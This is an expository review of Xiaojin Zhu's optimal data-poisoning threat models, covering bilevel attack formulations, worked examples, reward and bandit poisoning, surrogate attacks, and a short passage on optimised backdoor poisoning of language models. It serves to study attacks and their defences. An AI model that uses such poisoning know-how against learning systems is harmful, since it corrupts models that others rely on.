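# Limitations and criticisms of Xiaojin Zhu's optimal-attack threat models

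## What is an optimal attack in Zhu's work?

Xiaojin (Jerry) Zhu is a professor of computer science at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studies machine learning, particularly how to choose the best data for teaching a learner. He and several co-authors have treated attacks on learning systems as optimisation problems, in which an attacker looks for the change to the data that produces the desired model with the least effort.

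A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training data. For a spam filter, these are past emails, each with features, such as how often certain words occur, and a label, spam or not spam. An algorithm called the learner turns the data into a model, usually by searching for the numerical settings, or parameters, that minimise error on the data. Anyone who can change the data can therefore change the model without touching the learner's code. This is called data poisoning, or a training-set attack. A test-time attack instead leaves the model unchanged and disguises a single input. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, expected poisoning to spread as cars, robots and wearable devices kept learning during use, because an attacker who cannot break into such a device may still be able to feed it data.

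### From teacher to attacker

Zhu came to poisoning from education. Machine teaching takes a target model and a known learner, and finds the best training set for leading that learner to that target. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, called this an inverse problem to machine learning, which starts with data and ends with a model. He hoped to use it to improve lessons for people.

A teacher who already has a model may still need to teach it to a student through examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic but cannot put that knowledge directly into a student's mind. The geologist has to choose samples to show the student, and some choices are far better than others.

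A toy problem from the same overview shows how much better a designed training set can be than a random one. A learner must find a threshold between 0 and 1 from numbers labelled negative if they lie below it and positive otherwise. With n random examples, the gaps between neighbours are about 1/n wide, so an error of 0.001 takes roughly 1,000 examples. A learner that can ask for the label of any number can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about ten. However small the permitted error, a teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, no further apart than that error. The advantage was modest with human students, whose learning the teacher can only approximate. In the slides for *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) reported 72.5% test accuracy on a categorisation task after a designed training set, against 69.8% after a random one.

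The same mathematics applies to a teacher who means harm. Suppose a spam filter keeps adjusting itself to new mail. An attacker who knows its algorithm can send emails designed to shift its threshold until certain spam gets through. Zhu and colleagues describe this attacker as a teacher and the filter as an unsuspecting student. A teacher building a lesson from scratch tries to minimize the number of examples, whereas an attacker who poisons training data usually starts with someone else's data and tries to change it as little as possible.

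### The formulation

Mei and Zhu wrote the attacker's problem in a form that covers many learners and many kinds of tampering. In slightly simplified notation:

Choose D from A to minimise R(θ(D)) + E(D, D₀),

where θ(D) is the θ in Θ that minimises L(D, θ), subject to g(θ) ≤ 0 and h(θ) = 0.

D₀ is the original training set, and D is the set the attacker replaces it with. A is the collection of data sets the attacker can choose from, for example all those that differ from D₀ in at most 20 items, or all those with altered features but the original labels. The remaining symbols in the lower line describe the learner. θ stands for a model's parameters, and Θ for the range of models the learner can choose from. L is the learner's objective, typically its error on the data plus a penalty on extreme parameters, while g and h express any further constraints on the model. θ(D) is the model trained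 on D.

R is the attacker risk, which measures how far the learned model is from what the attacker wants. If the attacker has a target model θ∗, R can be the distance between θ(D) and θ∗. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, a technical report of the same year, Mei and Zhu (2015) call this an attractive attack. They also describe a repulsive attack, where the attacker has no target and only wants the model to end up as far as possible from the one that clean data would have given.

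E is the attacker effort, which measures how much the data changed. It might count the altered items or add up the sizes of the alterations. The technical report includes effort as a proxy for the chance of detection, which rises with more manipulation. An optimal attack is the allowed data set with the smallest sum of risk and effort, as the analyst has defined the two.

The problem is bilevel because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker chooses D, but the score of any D depends on θ(D), which is the solution of the learner's minimisation. Comparing two data sets therefore means working out what the learner would do with each. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, but Mei and Zhu solved theirs for convex learners by replacing the training step with equations that hold at its optimum. They also had to assume that the attacker fully knows the learning algorithm, which they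 called a strong assumption and a starting point.

They tested the method on two classifiers. The first was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, trained to tell better wines from worse using 1,600 wines with 11 measured features each. The attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only feature that mattered. The optimised attack reduced the attacker risk to zero with an effort of 370, while a naive attack, which moved every wine to the nearest point that comfortably fitted the target model, needed 515. The second classifier was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each class, trained on 4,601 emails. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit". The optimised attack needed an effort of 232, compared with 390 for setting the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email.

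These experiments are demonstrations, and Mei and Zhu described the attack goals as fictitious. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) points out that the logistic regression test used a single data set and artificially generated target weights. The optimised attacks took less effort than two crude alternatives, but the experiments did not measure how an attack would fare against a working spam filter.

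### Lake Mendota

The clearest example in the 2015 paper uses ice records from Lake Mendota, beside Madison, Wisconsin, where observers have recorded freezing and thawing since the 1850s. Knox (1995), in *History of Madison Lakes Ice Duration*, lists 107 frozen days for the winter of 1900–01, 65 for 1931–32 and 115 for the winter after that. Mei and Zhu fitted a straight line to the 101 yearly counts from 1900 to 2000 by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope was about −0.1, a loss of about one frozen day per decade, which indicates warming.

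The attacker wants to hide the warming and may change the counts but not the years. The attacker risk is zero if the slope is zero or more and infinite otherwise, so the optimal attack is the change to the counts that makes the line flat with the least effort.

Write d for a year's distance from the middle year, 1950, so that d runs from −50 to 50. The least-squares slope is the sum of d times the count, divided by the sum of d². That divisor is 2 × (1² + 2² + … + 50²) = 2 × 42,925 = 85,850. If the attacker adds δ days to each year's count, with a different δ for each year, the slope rises by the sum of d × δ divided by 85,850. Raising it by 0.1 therefore requires

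sum of d × δ = 0.1 × 85,850 = 8,585.

Many sets of changes satisfy this equation, and the effort function determines which one is optimal. Suppose effort is the sum of the squared changes. One big change then takes far more effort than many small ones, and the solution with the least effort changes each year's count in proportion to the year's distance from the middle: δ = 0.1 × d. The largest changes are at the two ends, where the count for 2000 goes up by 5 days and the count for 1900 goes down by 5. The count for 1975 goes up by 2.5, and the count for 1950 doesn't change.

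If effort is instead the sum of the absolute changes, changing any count by one day takes the same effort, so the attacker should make the whole change where each day tilts the line most, at an end of the record. There d is 50, and 8,585 / 50 = 171.7. The attacker adds about 172 days to the last count and leaves the other hundred unchanged. Subtracting 172 days from the first count would flatten the line equally well, but would make that count negative.

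Which attack is smaller depends on how the changes are measured. In absolute terms, the spread-out changes total 255 days, compared with 172 for the single change. In squared terms, the spread-out changes total about 860, compared with about 29,500 for the single change.

All these figures depend on the rounded slope. If the unrounded value were −0.12, the single change would be 206 days. Mei and Zhu derive their general formulas for a positive slope that the attacker wants to push down to zero or below. The lake's slope is negative and the attacker pushes it up, so every change has the opposite sign but the same size.

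Someone reading the record would be unlikely to notice shifts of up to 5 days, because winters can differ by 50, but an addition of 172 days would stand out because it is longer than any freeze ever observed on the lake. The Wisconsin State Climatology Office's *History of Ice Freezing and Thawing on Lake Mendota* gives the longest as 161 days, in 1880–81. Both attacks are still optimal under the effort function that the analyst wrote down, which may or may not reflect how easy an attack is to detect.

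### The control version

The 2015 formulation treats training as a single event that turns a dataset into a model. Many learners instead update the model a little with each new item. For these learners, *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) uses optimal control, the branch of mathematics concerned with choosing inputs over time to steer a system with the least effort. Machine teaching was already closely linked to control. *Machine Teaching*, the web page of Zhu's research group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, defines it as "the control of machine learning".

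In the control version the system is the learner. Its state at step t is the current model, wₜ. The input is the training item that the attacker supplies at that step, with features xₜ and label yₜ. The dynamics are the rule that produces the next state from the current state and the input, and for a learner that takes one gradient step per item the rule is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, xₜ, yₜ).

Here ℓ is the model's error on the item, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows fastest as the parameters change, and ηₜ is the step size. The learner takes a small step in the opposite direction to fit the item a little better, so the attacker controls the direction of the step by choosing the item.

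Two kinds of cost replace effort and risk, and an optimal attack is the sequence of items with the smallest total cost. The attacker incurs a running cost at every step, such as the distance between the poisoned item and the clean one it replaces, or a flat 1 per item if the aim is a short attack. The final cost depends only on the last model and measures how far it is from what the attacker wanted.

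If there is only one step, the control problem reduces to the earlier one. The input is a whole training set, the dynamics are a complete training run, the running cost is the attacker effort and the final cost is the attacker risk. Zhu calls this batch case a degenerate control problem and concedes that control theory may have few ready-made algorithms for it.

The theory is more useful over many steps, because an item that looks best now may lead to a worse position later. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, tested this on a least-squares learner with a step size of 0.01. From three starting points, a greedy teacher, who always picks the item that immediately brings the model closest to the target, needed 219, 241 and 310 items, while sequences planned as a whole needed 151, 153 and 259. The items were harmless teaching examples,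 but a poisoner who wanted to finish quickly would do the same calculation.

### Why compute attacks at all

Mei and Zhu wrote at the end of the 2015 paper that their ultimate goal was to design defences. They did not think existing work on robust learning would work for this. In that work, a learner trains on clean data and prepares for corrupted inputs later, but poisoning corrupts the training data itself.

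They proposed using optimal attacks to show human analysts where to look. If the optimal attack under absolute effort always moves an extreme point by a large amount, an analyst should check the extreme points. In the spam experiment, the attack sharply raised the count of the word "credit" in legitimate emails, and in the wine experiment it raised the alcohol values of good wines. An analyst reading thousands of rows might miss either pattern but could easily check for it once a calculation had identified it.

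Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) extend the idea in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*. They start from a few items whose labels an expert has verified, and search for the smallest set of label changes in the rest of the data that would make the learner classify the verified items correctly. Human experts then review the labels flagged by this search. This is also a bilevel problem, but a defender solves it instead of an attacker, and it applies to honest mistakes as well as sabotage.

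A defence of this kind is only as good as the attack model it is based on. That model faces four objections, several of which Zhu raised first: it assumes the attacker knows too much, the optimisation is hard, the first methods did not extend to deep networks, and studying an optimal attacker may teach us little about real ones.

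## How much must the attacker know?

The attacker in Mei and Zhu's 2015 paper knows the original training set, the learning algorithm, the loss it minimises and the regularisation constant, which sets how heavily the learner penalises extreme parameters. The attack needs all of this because it improves the poisoned data in small steps, and each step requires calculating how the trained model would change if a data point moved slightly, which depends on the learner's exact objective. In the wine experiment, the regularisation constant was 1, and Mei and Zhu assumed that the attacker knew it.

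They called such full knowledge a strong assumption and a starting point. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already given their attacker the training data in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), and called this "generally, an unrealistic assumption". Zhu made a similar concession about the control version in 2018. Grey-box attackers, who know part of the learner's workings, and black-box attackers, who know none, do not fully know the dynamics, so an optimal attack is harder for them to find.

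### What a wrong guess costs

The 2018 overview by Zhu and colleagues has an example small enough to work by hand. The learner uses ridge regression, which fits a line while penalising steep slopes. Here the line passes through the origin, so the model is a single slope θ. Trained on one point (x, y), the learner picks the θ that minimises

½(θx − y)² + ½cθ²,

where c is the regularisation constant. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so x(θx − y) + cθ = 0, which gives

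θ = xy / (x² + c).

A teacher wants the learner to learn a slope of 1 and believes that c is 1. The teacher therefore chooses the point (1, 2), which would give a slope of 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. If c is really 2, the learner gets 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3, which is a third too low. The right point would have been (1, 3).

The error is smaller if the point lies further out. A learner with c = 1 learns a slope of 1 from any point of the form (x, x + 1/x). From the same point, a learner with c = 2 learns a slope of (x² + 1) / (x² + 2), which is 2/3 at x = 1 but about 0.99 at x = 10. An attacker who doesn't know c can therefore compensate with more extreme data, though this makes the attack easier to spot. Zhu and colleagues note, however, that a teacher who is unsure of the constant can't teach the target exactly with any finite training set.

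### Probing, hedging and trial and error

Suppose the teacher knows that the student runs ridge regression but doesn't know c. The teacher can probe for it by sending (1, 2) and then asking the student for a prediction at x = 1. An answer of 2/3 means that 2 / (1 + c) = 2/3, so c = 2. A second copy of (1, 2) then brings the student to the target, because two copies give 4 / (2 + 2) = 1. Zhu and colleagues allow for noisy answers, in which case the teacher may need several. Probing works only if the victim answers questions while it is still learning and the attacker has guessed the right family of learner.

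A teacher who can't ask questions can plan for a range of students. Zhu and colleagues wrote this version for a classroom in which everyone gets the same lesson, but an attacker unsure which of several learners is in use has the same problem. If c is either 1 or 2 and the teacher sends (1, y), the student learns a slope of y/2 or y/3. Minimizing the larger of the two errors gives y = 2.4 and slopes of 1.2 and 0.8. Minimizing the average squared error, with both students equally likely, gives y ≈ 2.31 and slopes of about 1.15 and 0.77. Both plans reduce the largest possible error from a third to less than a quarter, but neither student learns a slope of exactly 1. The attacker also needs a list of candidates that includes the real learner and, to minimize the average error, a probability for each.

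The last option is to treat the learner as a black box. The attacker submits a training set, observes only how far the result is from the goal, and tries another. This requires no knowledge of the algorithm, but the attacker must be able to make the learner retrain many times and measure each result, which is impossible for someone with a single chance to slip data into a training run.

All of these methods relax the 2015 assumption by replacing knowledge of the learner with answers to queries, a good list of candidate learners or repeated training runs. Whether that helps the attacker depends on the victim. An attacker has many chances to probe a public spam filter that updates daily, but almost no chance to probe a model that a company trains once in private.

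### Poisoning a stream of data

The 2015 attacker also sees the whole training set before acting. Nobody can do this on a shopping site, where data arrive one item at a time. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker who sees each item as it arrives and may alter it before the learner uses it, but doesn't know the future items or the distribution that produces them.

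The attacker estimates the distribution from the items seen so far, uses that estimate to simulate future items, and plans the best alterations for the next stretch. It makes only the first alteration, waits for the next real item and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. A second version trains an attack policy with deep reinforcement learning before the attack begins, then applies it without replanning.

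In the first test, the learner sorted numbers into two clusters centred on −1 and 1, and the attacker wanted to move the centres to −3 and 3. The attacker tried to minimise a score that combined the distance from that target with the size of the alterations, giving later items less weight. Over 500 items, the score was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with a greedy attacker, who looks only at the current item. The replanning attacker scored 1,265 and the trained policy 1,267. A clairvoyant attacker who knew all 500 items in advance scored 1,256, so not knowing future items raised the scores of the replanning attacker and the trained policy by less than 1%.

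Zhang and colleagues then tested the attacks on ten tasks using real data. The replanning attack matched the clairvoyant one on the seven tasks where it could look 80 items ahead. On the other three, a limit on computing time cut the look-ahead to 20 items, and the trained policy did better than replanning.

They also proved that the penalty for having to estimate the distribution shrinks as the attacker sees more data, in proportion to 1/√n for n items. This bound is weak at the settings used in the experiments. If C is the largest possible cost of one step and ε is the error in the estimated distribution, the bound on the penalty is 9,900 × C × ε. The total cost can't exceed 100 × C, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are better evidence, although they cover an easy case in which every item is drawn independently from a distribution that never changes.

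The paper deals convincingly with an attacker who doesn't know the future data, but barely covers one who doesn't know the learner. Its attacker still knows the learner's update rule and starting model, and sees the current model at every step. In the real-data tests the attacker also had 1,000 clean items beforehand. The trained policy doesn't need the update rule as a formula, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using it for black-box attacks, but the attacker must still train it against the learner or a good copy.

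### Unknown learners in unknown environments

Zhu has also worked on attacks against reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In reward poisoning, the attacker changes the rewards that the agent sees. Zhu co-wrote a 2020 attack of this kind that adapts the false rewards to what the agent has learned so far. An outside paper, *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020), objects that this attack and several others assume the attacker knows both the agent's model and the parameters of its environment. That may be possible when the environment is a small table of states and actions, but it is hard in large environments and with modern deep learners.

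Zhu and three co-authors took up the same problem in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Their example is a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to climb a shopping site's rankings but has little idea how the ranking algorithm works. The earlier attacks are no use to this seller, and Zhu and his co-authors concede that the threats anticipated in that earlier work "might be pessimistic".

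The U2 attack targets a series of learners that take turns in the same environment, such as virtual assistants learning similar tasks for different users. The attacker wants them all to adopt a certain policy, and is penalized for every change to a reward and for every step on which a learner departs from that policy. An attacker who knew the environment would leave the rewards for the desired actions alone and lower the others just enough to make the desired policy best by a set margin.

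U2 first has to find out how much to lower the rewards. It begins by replacing every reward with 0 or 1 at random. No action then has a higher average reward than any other, so a competent learner keeps trying them all while the attacker records the true rewards and where each action leads. For the remaining learners, U2 lowers the rewards by enough to succeed in every environment that fits these records.

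Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the average cost of this attack can come close to that of the best white-box attack if there are enough learners and each runs for long enough. The proof assumes only that the learners are "no-regret", meaning that mistakes make up a shrinking share of their actions. Most efficient algorithms in the field have this property. The attacker no longer needs to know which algorithm the victim uses, only that it is no-regret. Within Zhu's own work, this result is the most complete answer to the objection.

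The answer is less complete for the environment. The attacker must see every state, action and reward, be able to change every reward, and know the finite sets of possible states and actions. The guarantee can also require a huge number of observations. With ten states, two actions, rewards that span one unit with noise of the same size, a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,000 learners, the formula in the proof gives nearly 200 million observations of each state-action pair for 95% confidence that no reward cut is more than one unit larger than necessary. That figure is an upper limit and a real attack might need far fewer, but the seller in the example would struggle to collect even a small fraction of it.

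### Surrogate models

An attacker who can neither query nor observe the learner can train a surrogate model, optimise the poison against that, and hope that it also works on the real learner. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, tested this on spam and ransomware detection, using two linear classifiers and a small neural network with ten hidden neurons. They used 100 training examples and up to 20 poisoned points in an availability attack, which aims to raise the overall error rate. When the attacker had full knowledge and controlled 15% of the data, the error on spam rose to as much as 30% for the linear classifiers and 25% for the network.

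Poison made for one linear classifier worked about as well on the other. It also hurt the neural network, but less. Poison made for the neural network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. In a separate test on handwritten digits, poison made for logistic regression had no effect on a convolutional network, a deep network designed for images.

The attacker in these experiments used a surrogate in place of knowledge of the learner, but still had the victim's true training set. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe that existing attacks on training data alone "implicitly assume the attacker knows the whole dataset". Their survey, which includes Mei and Zhu's attack, lists attacks with less information as an open problem.

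*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough test of what happens when the attacker guesses the learner wrongly. It examined targeted attacks, which try to get one chosen image misclassified, on deep networks. None of the attacks was Zhu's, so the results bear on poisoning attacks as a class, not on his 2015 method itself. In settings close to those of the original papers, the feature collision attack succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. Both fell below 20% against networks with a different architecture from the one used to make the poison. Success rates also fell, to 51% for feature collision and 19% for convex polytope, when the victim's training procedure included randomly flipping and cropping images, which is standard practice.

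Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a standard benchmark. In one part of it, the victim adapts an already trained network to a new task. The strongest attack in that part, Bullseye polytope, succeeded 85% of the time on one set of images when the attacker had the victim's network, and 8.5% of the time when the victim used a different one. On a second set of images, the figures were 100% and 10.5%.

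Some attackers have done better by optimising against many surrogate models at once, which extends the plan for the average student to a larger scale. Goldblum and colleagues report that MetaPoison, an attack designed for deep networks, used this approach to poison models trained by Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service.

Recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, still finds that many attacks depend on knowing a specific model or architecture. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that attacks through surrogates "suffer a severe performance drop", but they base this claim on the Schwarzschild benchmark, not a new test.

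Backdoor attacks, which train a model to misbehave whenever an input contains a trigger that the attacker adds later, have produced more favourable results for attackers. A simple trigger need not be tailored to the victim's architecture, so the attack depends less on guessing that architecture correctly. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that its attack on an image classifier still worked when the surrogate and the victim differed in both architecture and training algorithm.

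*Pick Your Poison* (2026) tests the same thing on language models. It took ten sets of poisoned examples chosen by optimisation on one model, LLaMA-3-8B, and ten sets chosen at random, and tried them all on nine other models without further tuning. Five of the nine were also LLaMA models, and four came from other families. Many of the optimised sets beat the random average when the backdoor was meant to make a model refuse requests or comply with them, but results were mixed when it was meant to make the model produce a command. Some of the advantage that optimisation adds over random selection evidently survives a change of model.

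### The case for assuming full knowledge

Defenders of the white-box assumption reply that a system's security shouldn't rely on secrecy. Cryptographers have long designed systems assuming that the enemy knows everything except the key. A learning system often has fewer secrets than a cipher, because many developers start from the same few public models and the training data may be public too. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack that exploits these shared models by collecting many standard models and making poison that works on all of them. They consider this threat quite realistic.

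A second reply is that full knowledge is the right assumption for a stress test. Biggio and colleagues defended their use of it as a worst-case analysis, and Muñoz-González and colleagues use the fully informed attacker to estimate the most damage a system could suffer. Xu and colleagues kept to the white-box setting for the same reason. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything should also hold against one who knows less, provided the test uses the strongest available attack.

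Even full knowledge doesn't guarantee success. Xu and colleagues ran 900 white-box attacks on images of planes, each with eight separate training runs. The average success rate was 79%, but results varied widely. While 59% of the attacks worked every time, 17% worked in fewer than 40% of their runs.

Both replies are good reasons to test defences against a fully informed attacker, but not to treat the success rates from such tests as forecasts. In the Schwarzschild benchmark, the same attack worked 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's network and 8.5% of the time when the attacker had to guess. A company deciding how much to spend on protection needs to know which kind of attacker it is likely to face.

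## Can the optimal attack be computed, and does it reach deep networks?

An attacker who knows everything about a learner still has to find the best training set. If the attacker can flip any of 50 labels, there are 2⁵⁰ possible training sets, more than a quadrillion, and scoring each one requires training a model on it. Some methods can avoid checking them all, but Mei and Zhu warned in 2015 that bilevel problems like this one are NP-hard in general.

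A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, including scheduling and packing problems for which researchers have sought fast methods for decades without success. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no such method exists. But NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, and particular cases can be easy. For example, the attack on the Lake Mendota record has an exact formula.

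Zhu and colleagues state that even simple teaching problems include two standard NP-hard problems, subset sum and set cover. They don't give the proofs, but a small example shows the connection to subset sum, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact total. A learner's model might be a single number that starts at 0 and rises by the value of each training item. A teacher who must choose items from a fixed pool so that the model ends at exactly 1,000 has to solve subset sum.

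If a learner keeps every model consistent with the examples so far, finding the fewest examples that rule out all the wrong models is a set cover problem. Say there are six wrong models. Example A rules out models 1, 2, 4 and 5, example B rules out 1, 2 and 3, and example C rules out 4, 5 and 6. A teacher who starts with A, because it rules out the most models, still needs both B and C, which would have been enough without A. The best choice is easy to see here, but with thousands of models and examples, no known method finds it quickly in every case.

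This hardness does little to protect a victim. It makes it unlikely that any fast method always finds the best attack, but an attacker only needs a good enough attack.

### Replacing training with equations

Mei and Zhu's method avoids the search by using the KKT conditions, the equations that hold at the learner's optimum. For a learner without constraints, they simply require the slope of its objective to be zero. The ridge regression learner from the previous section, trained on one point (x, y), satisfies

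x(θx − y) + cθ = 0.

The attacker needs to know how θ responds when the data move. Implicit differentiation finds this without solving the equation for θ. If y changes by a small amount dy and θ responds by dθ, the left side must stay at zero, so

(x² + c) dθ − x dy = 0, which gives dθ/dy = x / (x² + c).

With x = 1 and c = 1, θ rises half as much as y does. Logistic regression has no formula for θ, but the same calculation still works. With many parameters, x² + c becomes a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, which the attacker has to invert.

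The attacker then trains the model, calculates its sensitivity to the data, moves the data slightly in the direction that lowers risk plus effort, brings any forbidden values back within the allowed range, and repeats these steps.

Suppose the attacker starts from the point (1, 2), which gives θ = 1, and wants θ = 1.5. Only y can change, the risk is ½(θ − 1.5)² and the effort is 0.05(y − 2)². With a step size of 1, the first step raises y to 2.25 and θ to 1.125. The second raises them to about 2.41 and 1.21. The loop settles at y ≈ 2.71 and θ ≈ 1.36, short of the target, because raising y further would increase the effort by more than it reduced the risk.

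The method has two main conditions. The learner's objective must be convex and regular, so that the equations identify the model that training would produce. The attacker must also make continuous changes, such as small shifts in a feature. Mei and Zhu left label changes, which are discrete, to future work.

The attacker's problem can be non-convex even when the learner's is convex. If y = 2 and c = 1 stay fixed and the attacker can change only x, then θ = 2x / (x² + 1). An attacker who wants θ = −0.5 could use x ≈ −0.27. But from x = 2, where θ = 0.8, the downhill direction is towards larger x, so gradient descent keeps increasing x while θ approaches 0, and it never reaches the solution at negative x. Mei and Zhu reported a proof that their attack on the support vector machine is convex, which rules out this failure. The 2015 paper makes no such claim for the attack on logistic regression,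 so "optimal" there means the best result the descent found.

### Settling for a good attack

Mei and Zhu returned to label changes in their technical report of the same year. Each label has a cost to flip, and the attacker has a fixed budget. The gain from a flip is how much it improves the target model's fit to the data. For example, if an item is labeled −1 and the target model gives it a score of +0.5, the support vector machine's loss is 1.5 before the flip and 0.5 after it, so the gain is 1.

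Choosing the flips with the largest total gain within the budget is the knapsack problem, like choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. It is NP-hard, but a greedy method can approximate the solution by repeatedly adding the flip with the most gain per unit of budget. Mei and Zhu cite a guarantee that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible gain.

That guarantee requires comparing the greedy result with the best single flip, a step missing from their description. Suppose the budget is 100, one flip costs 1 and gains 2, and another costs 100 and gains 100. The greedy method takes the first flip, has too little budget left for the second, and ends with 2% of the best gain. This hardly matters in their experiments, where flips cost between 1 and 10 and the budget is 700.

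A bigger limitation is that this objective leaves out training. It measures how well the target model fits the altered labels, but the learner may find another model that fits them better. Mei and Zhu concede in a footnote that the objective "is merely an encouragement" toward the target. The 39% is therefore a share of the objective's best possible value, and doesn't measure how close the learner gets to the target.

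The same report includes a case where the guarantee applies to the attacker's real goal. It applies because the learner, a nearest-neighbour classifier, solves no optimisation problem and simply gives each input the label of the closest training item. An attacker who adds items with positive labels makes the classifier label the inputs around them positive, and the greedy method achieves at least 39% of what the best choice of items would.

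### Planning over many steps

Zhu conceded in 2018 that treating attacks as control problems also "does not automatically produce efficient solutions", because the learner's dynamics are usually complex and highly nonlinear. Exact answers exist in special cases. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhu, 2019) describes a forecaster that predicts the next value of a series from a weighted sum of recent values. If the series also evolves linearly and the attacker's costs are quadratic, standard equations from control theory give the optimal attack.

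For their least-squares learner, Lessard and colleagues had to search numerically. They used a solver to check whether any training sequence of a given length reached the target, and looked for the shortest length that worked. In their most extreme test, the greedy teacher needed 10,581 items, while the planned sequence needed only 346.

The solver slowed down as sequences grew. From one starting point, it took 0.013 seconds to find a sequence of three items for a learner with large steps, and 59 seconds for one of 1,499 items for a learner with small steps. From another, a sequence of 2,570 items took 310 seconds. These times already benefit from a proof, which covers only this learner, that some optimal path in the continuous version of the problem always lies in a two-dimensional plane, however many parameters the learner has.

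Lessard and colleagues also used a test from control theory that every optimal path must pass, but some suboptimal paths pass it too. From one starting point, they found two paths that passed, one of which took longer than the other. A continuous approximation took only two to four seconds to compute whatever the learner's step size, but its smooth path is hard to convert into individual training items.

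Zhu's group gave up exact optimality when it attacked bandit algorithms. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, and receives a reward only for the arm it picks. For example, a news site might use one to choose articles, with clicks as the reward. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places an attacker between the algorithm and its rewards. Whenever the algorithm picks an arm other than the attacker's target arm, the attacker lowers the reward enough to make the chosen arm look worse than the target.

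A good bandit algorithm soon stops trying arms that look bad, so the attacker rarely has to intervene. The number and total size of the interventions grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. The proof covers UCB, a popular algorithm that picks the arm with the highest plausible reward. With two arms, and the attacker's safety margin set equal to the noise in the rewards, UCB picks the arm the attacker doesn't want at most 2 + 9 ln T times with high probability. That limit is about 85 times in 10,000 rounds and 126 times in a million.

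Zhu called this attack a "heuristic solution" in his 2019 slides, and its cost isn't the lowest possible. Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows T in advance can reduce the cost from the order of log T to the order of √(log T). In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), Zuo gave another attack with a cost of that order and proved the first lower bound on the cost of such attacks. A lower bound shows how much room for improvement remains, which an experiment can't do.

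### Why deep networks were out of reach

Muñoz-González and colleagues credit Mei and Zhu with bringing earlier attacks on convex learners into a single framework. They explain that the method fails on deep networks because it requires computing and inverting the Hessian. For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and the time needed to compute and invert it grows as p³.

The spam filter in the 2015 paper had 57 features and a constant term, so its Hessian had 58 × 58 = 3,364 entries, which take up about 13 kilobytes at 4 bytes each. A deep network with a million parameters is small, but its Hessian would have a trillion entries and take up 4 terabytes.

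The other obstacle is that the KKT equations hold only when training has reached the optimum, and the attacker has to train to the optimum again after every change to the data. Training for deep networks usually stops earlier. Their objectives are also nonconvex, so more than one model can have a gradient of zero.

The attacker can avoid the memory problem by computing only the Hessian's products with certain vectors. To get the product with a vector v, the attacker computes the gradient of the learner's objective at the current parameters and again after a tiny move in the direction of v, then divides the difference by the size of the move. Repeating this for a series of vectors gives the required answer without storing or inverting the Hessian. Each vector takes 4 megabytes for a million parameters.

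Koh and Liang used products of this kind in their 2017 work on influence functions, which estimate how each training item affects a model's predictions. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe Koh and Liang's attack as a first proof of concept against deep networks, but point out that it froze every layer except the last. The attack therefore optimised only against an ordinary logistic regression, which is convex. The shortcut also requires exact training.

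### Differentiating through training

Muñoz-González and colleagues removed that requirement with back-gradient optimisation. They treat training as a fixed number of update steps and work backwards through them to calculate how a poisoned point's influence passed through each one. Storing the model at every step would take too much memory, so the method recreates the earlier models by running the updates in reverse. The updates must be smooth, but the learner doesn't have to reach an optimum.

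The small neural network in their spam tests had only about 570 parameters. They also tried a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Adding ten poisoned images raised its error only slightly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. In the same test, poisoning raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%.

Back-gradient optimisation made it possible to calculate poison for a whole deep network, but the poison barely worked. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resilient. The test doesn't rule out a weak search as the explanation, since the attack adjusted one image at a time and went through the set only twice.

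Two attacks from 2020 were far more successful at the narrower task of getting one chosen image misclassified. MetaPoison, the attack that worked on a Google service, follows only a few training steps at a time. This keeps the computation manageable, but the attacker sees only the short-term effect of each change to the poison. MetaPoison repeats the process on several partly trained networks at different stages of training, so that the poison doesn't depend on one particular run.

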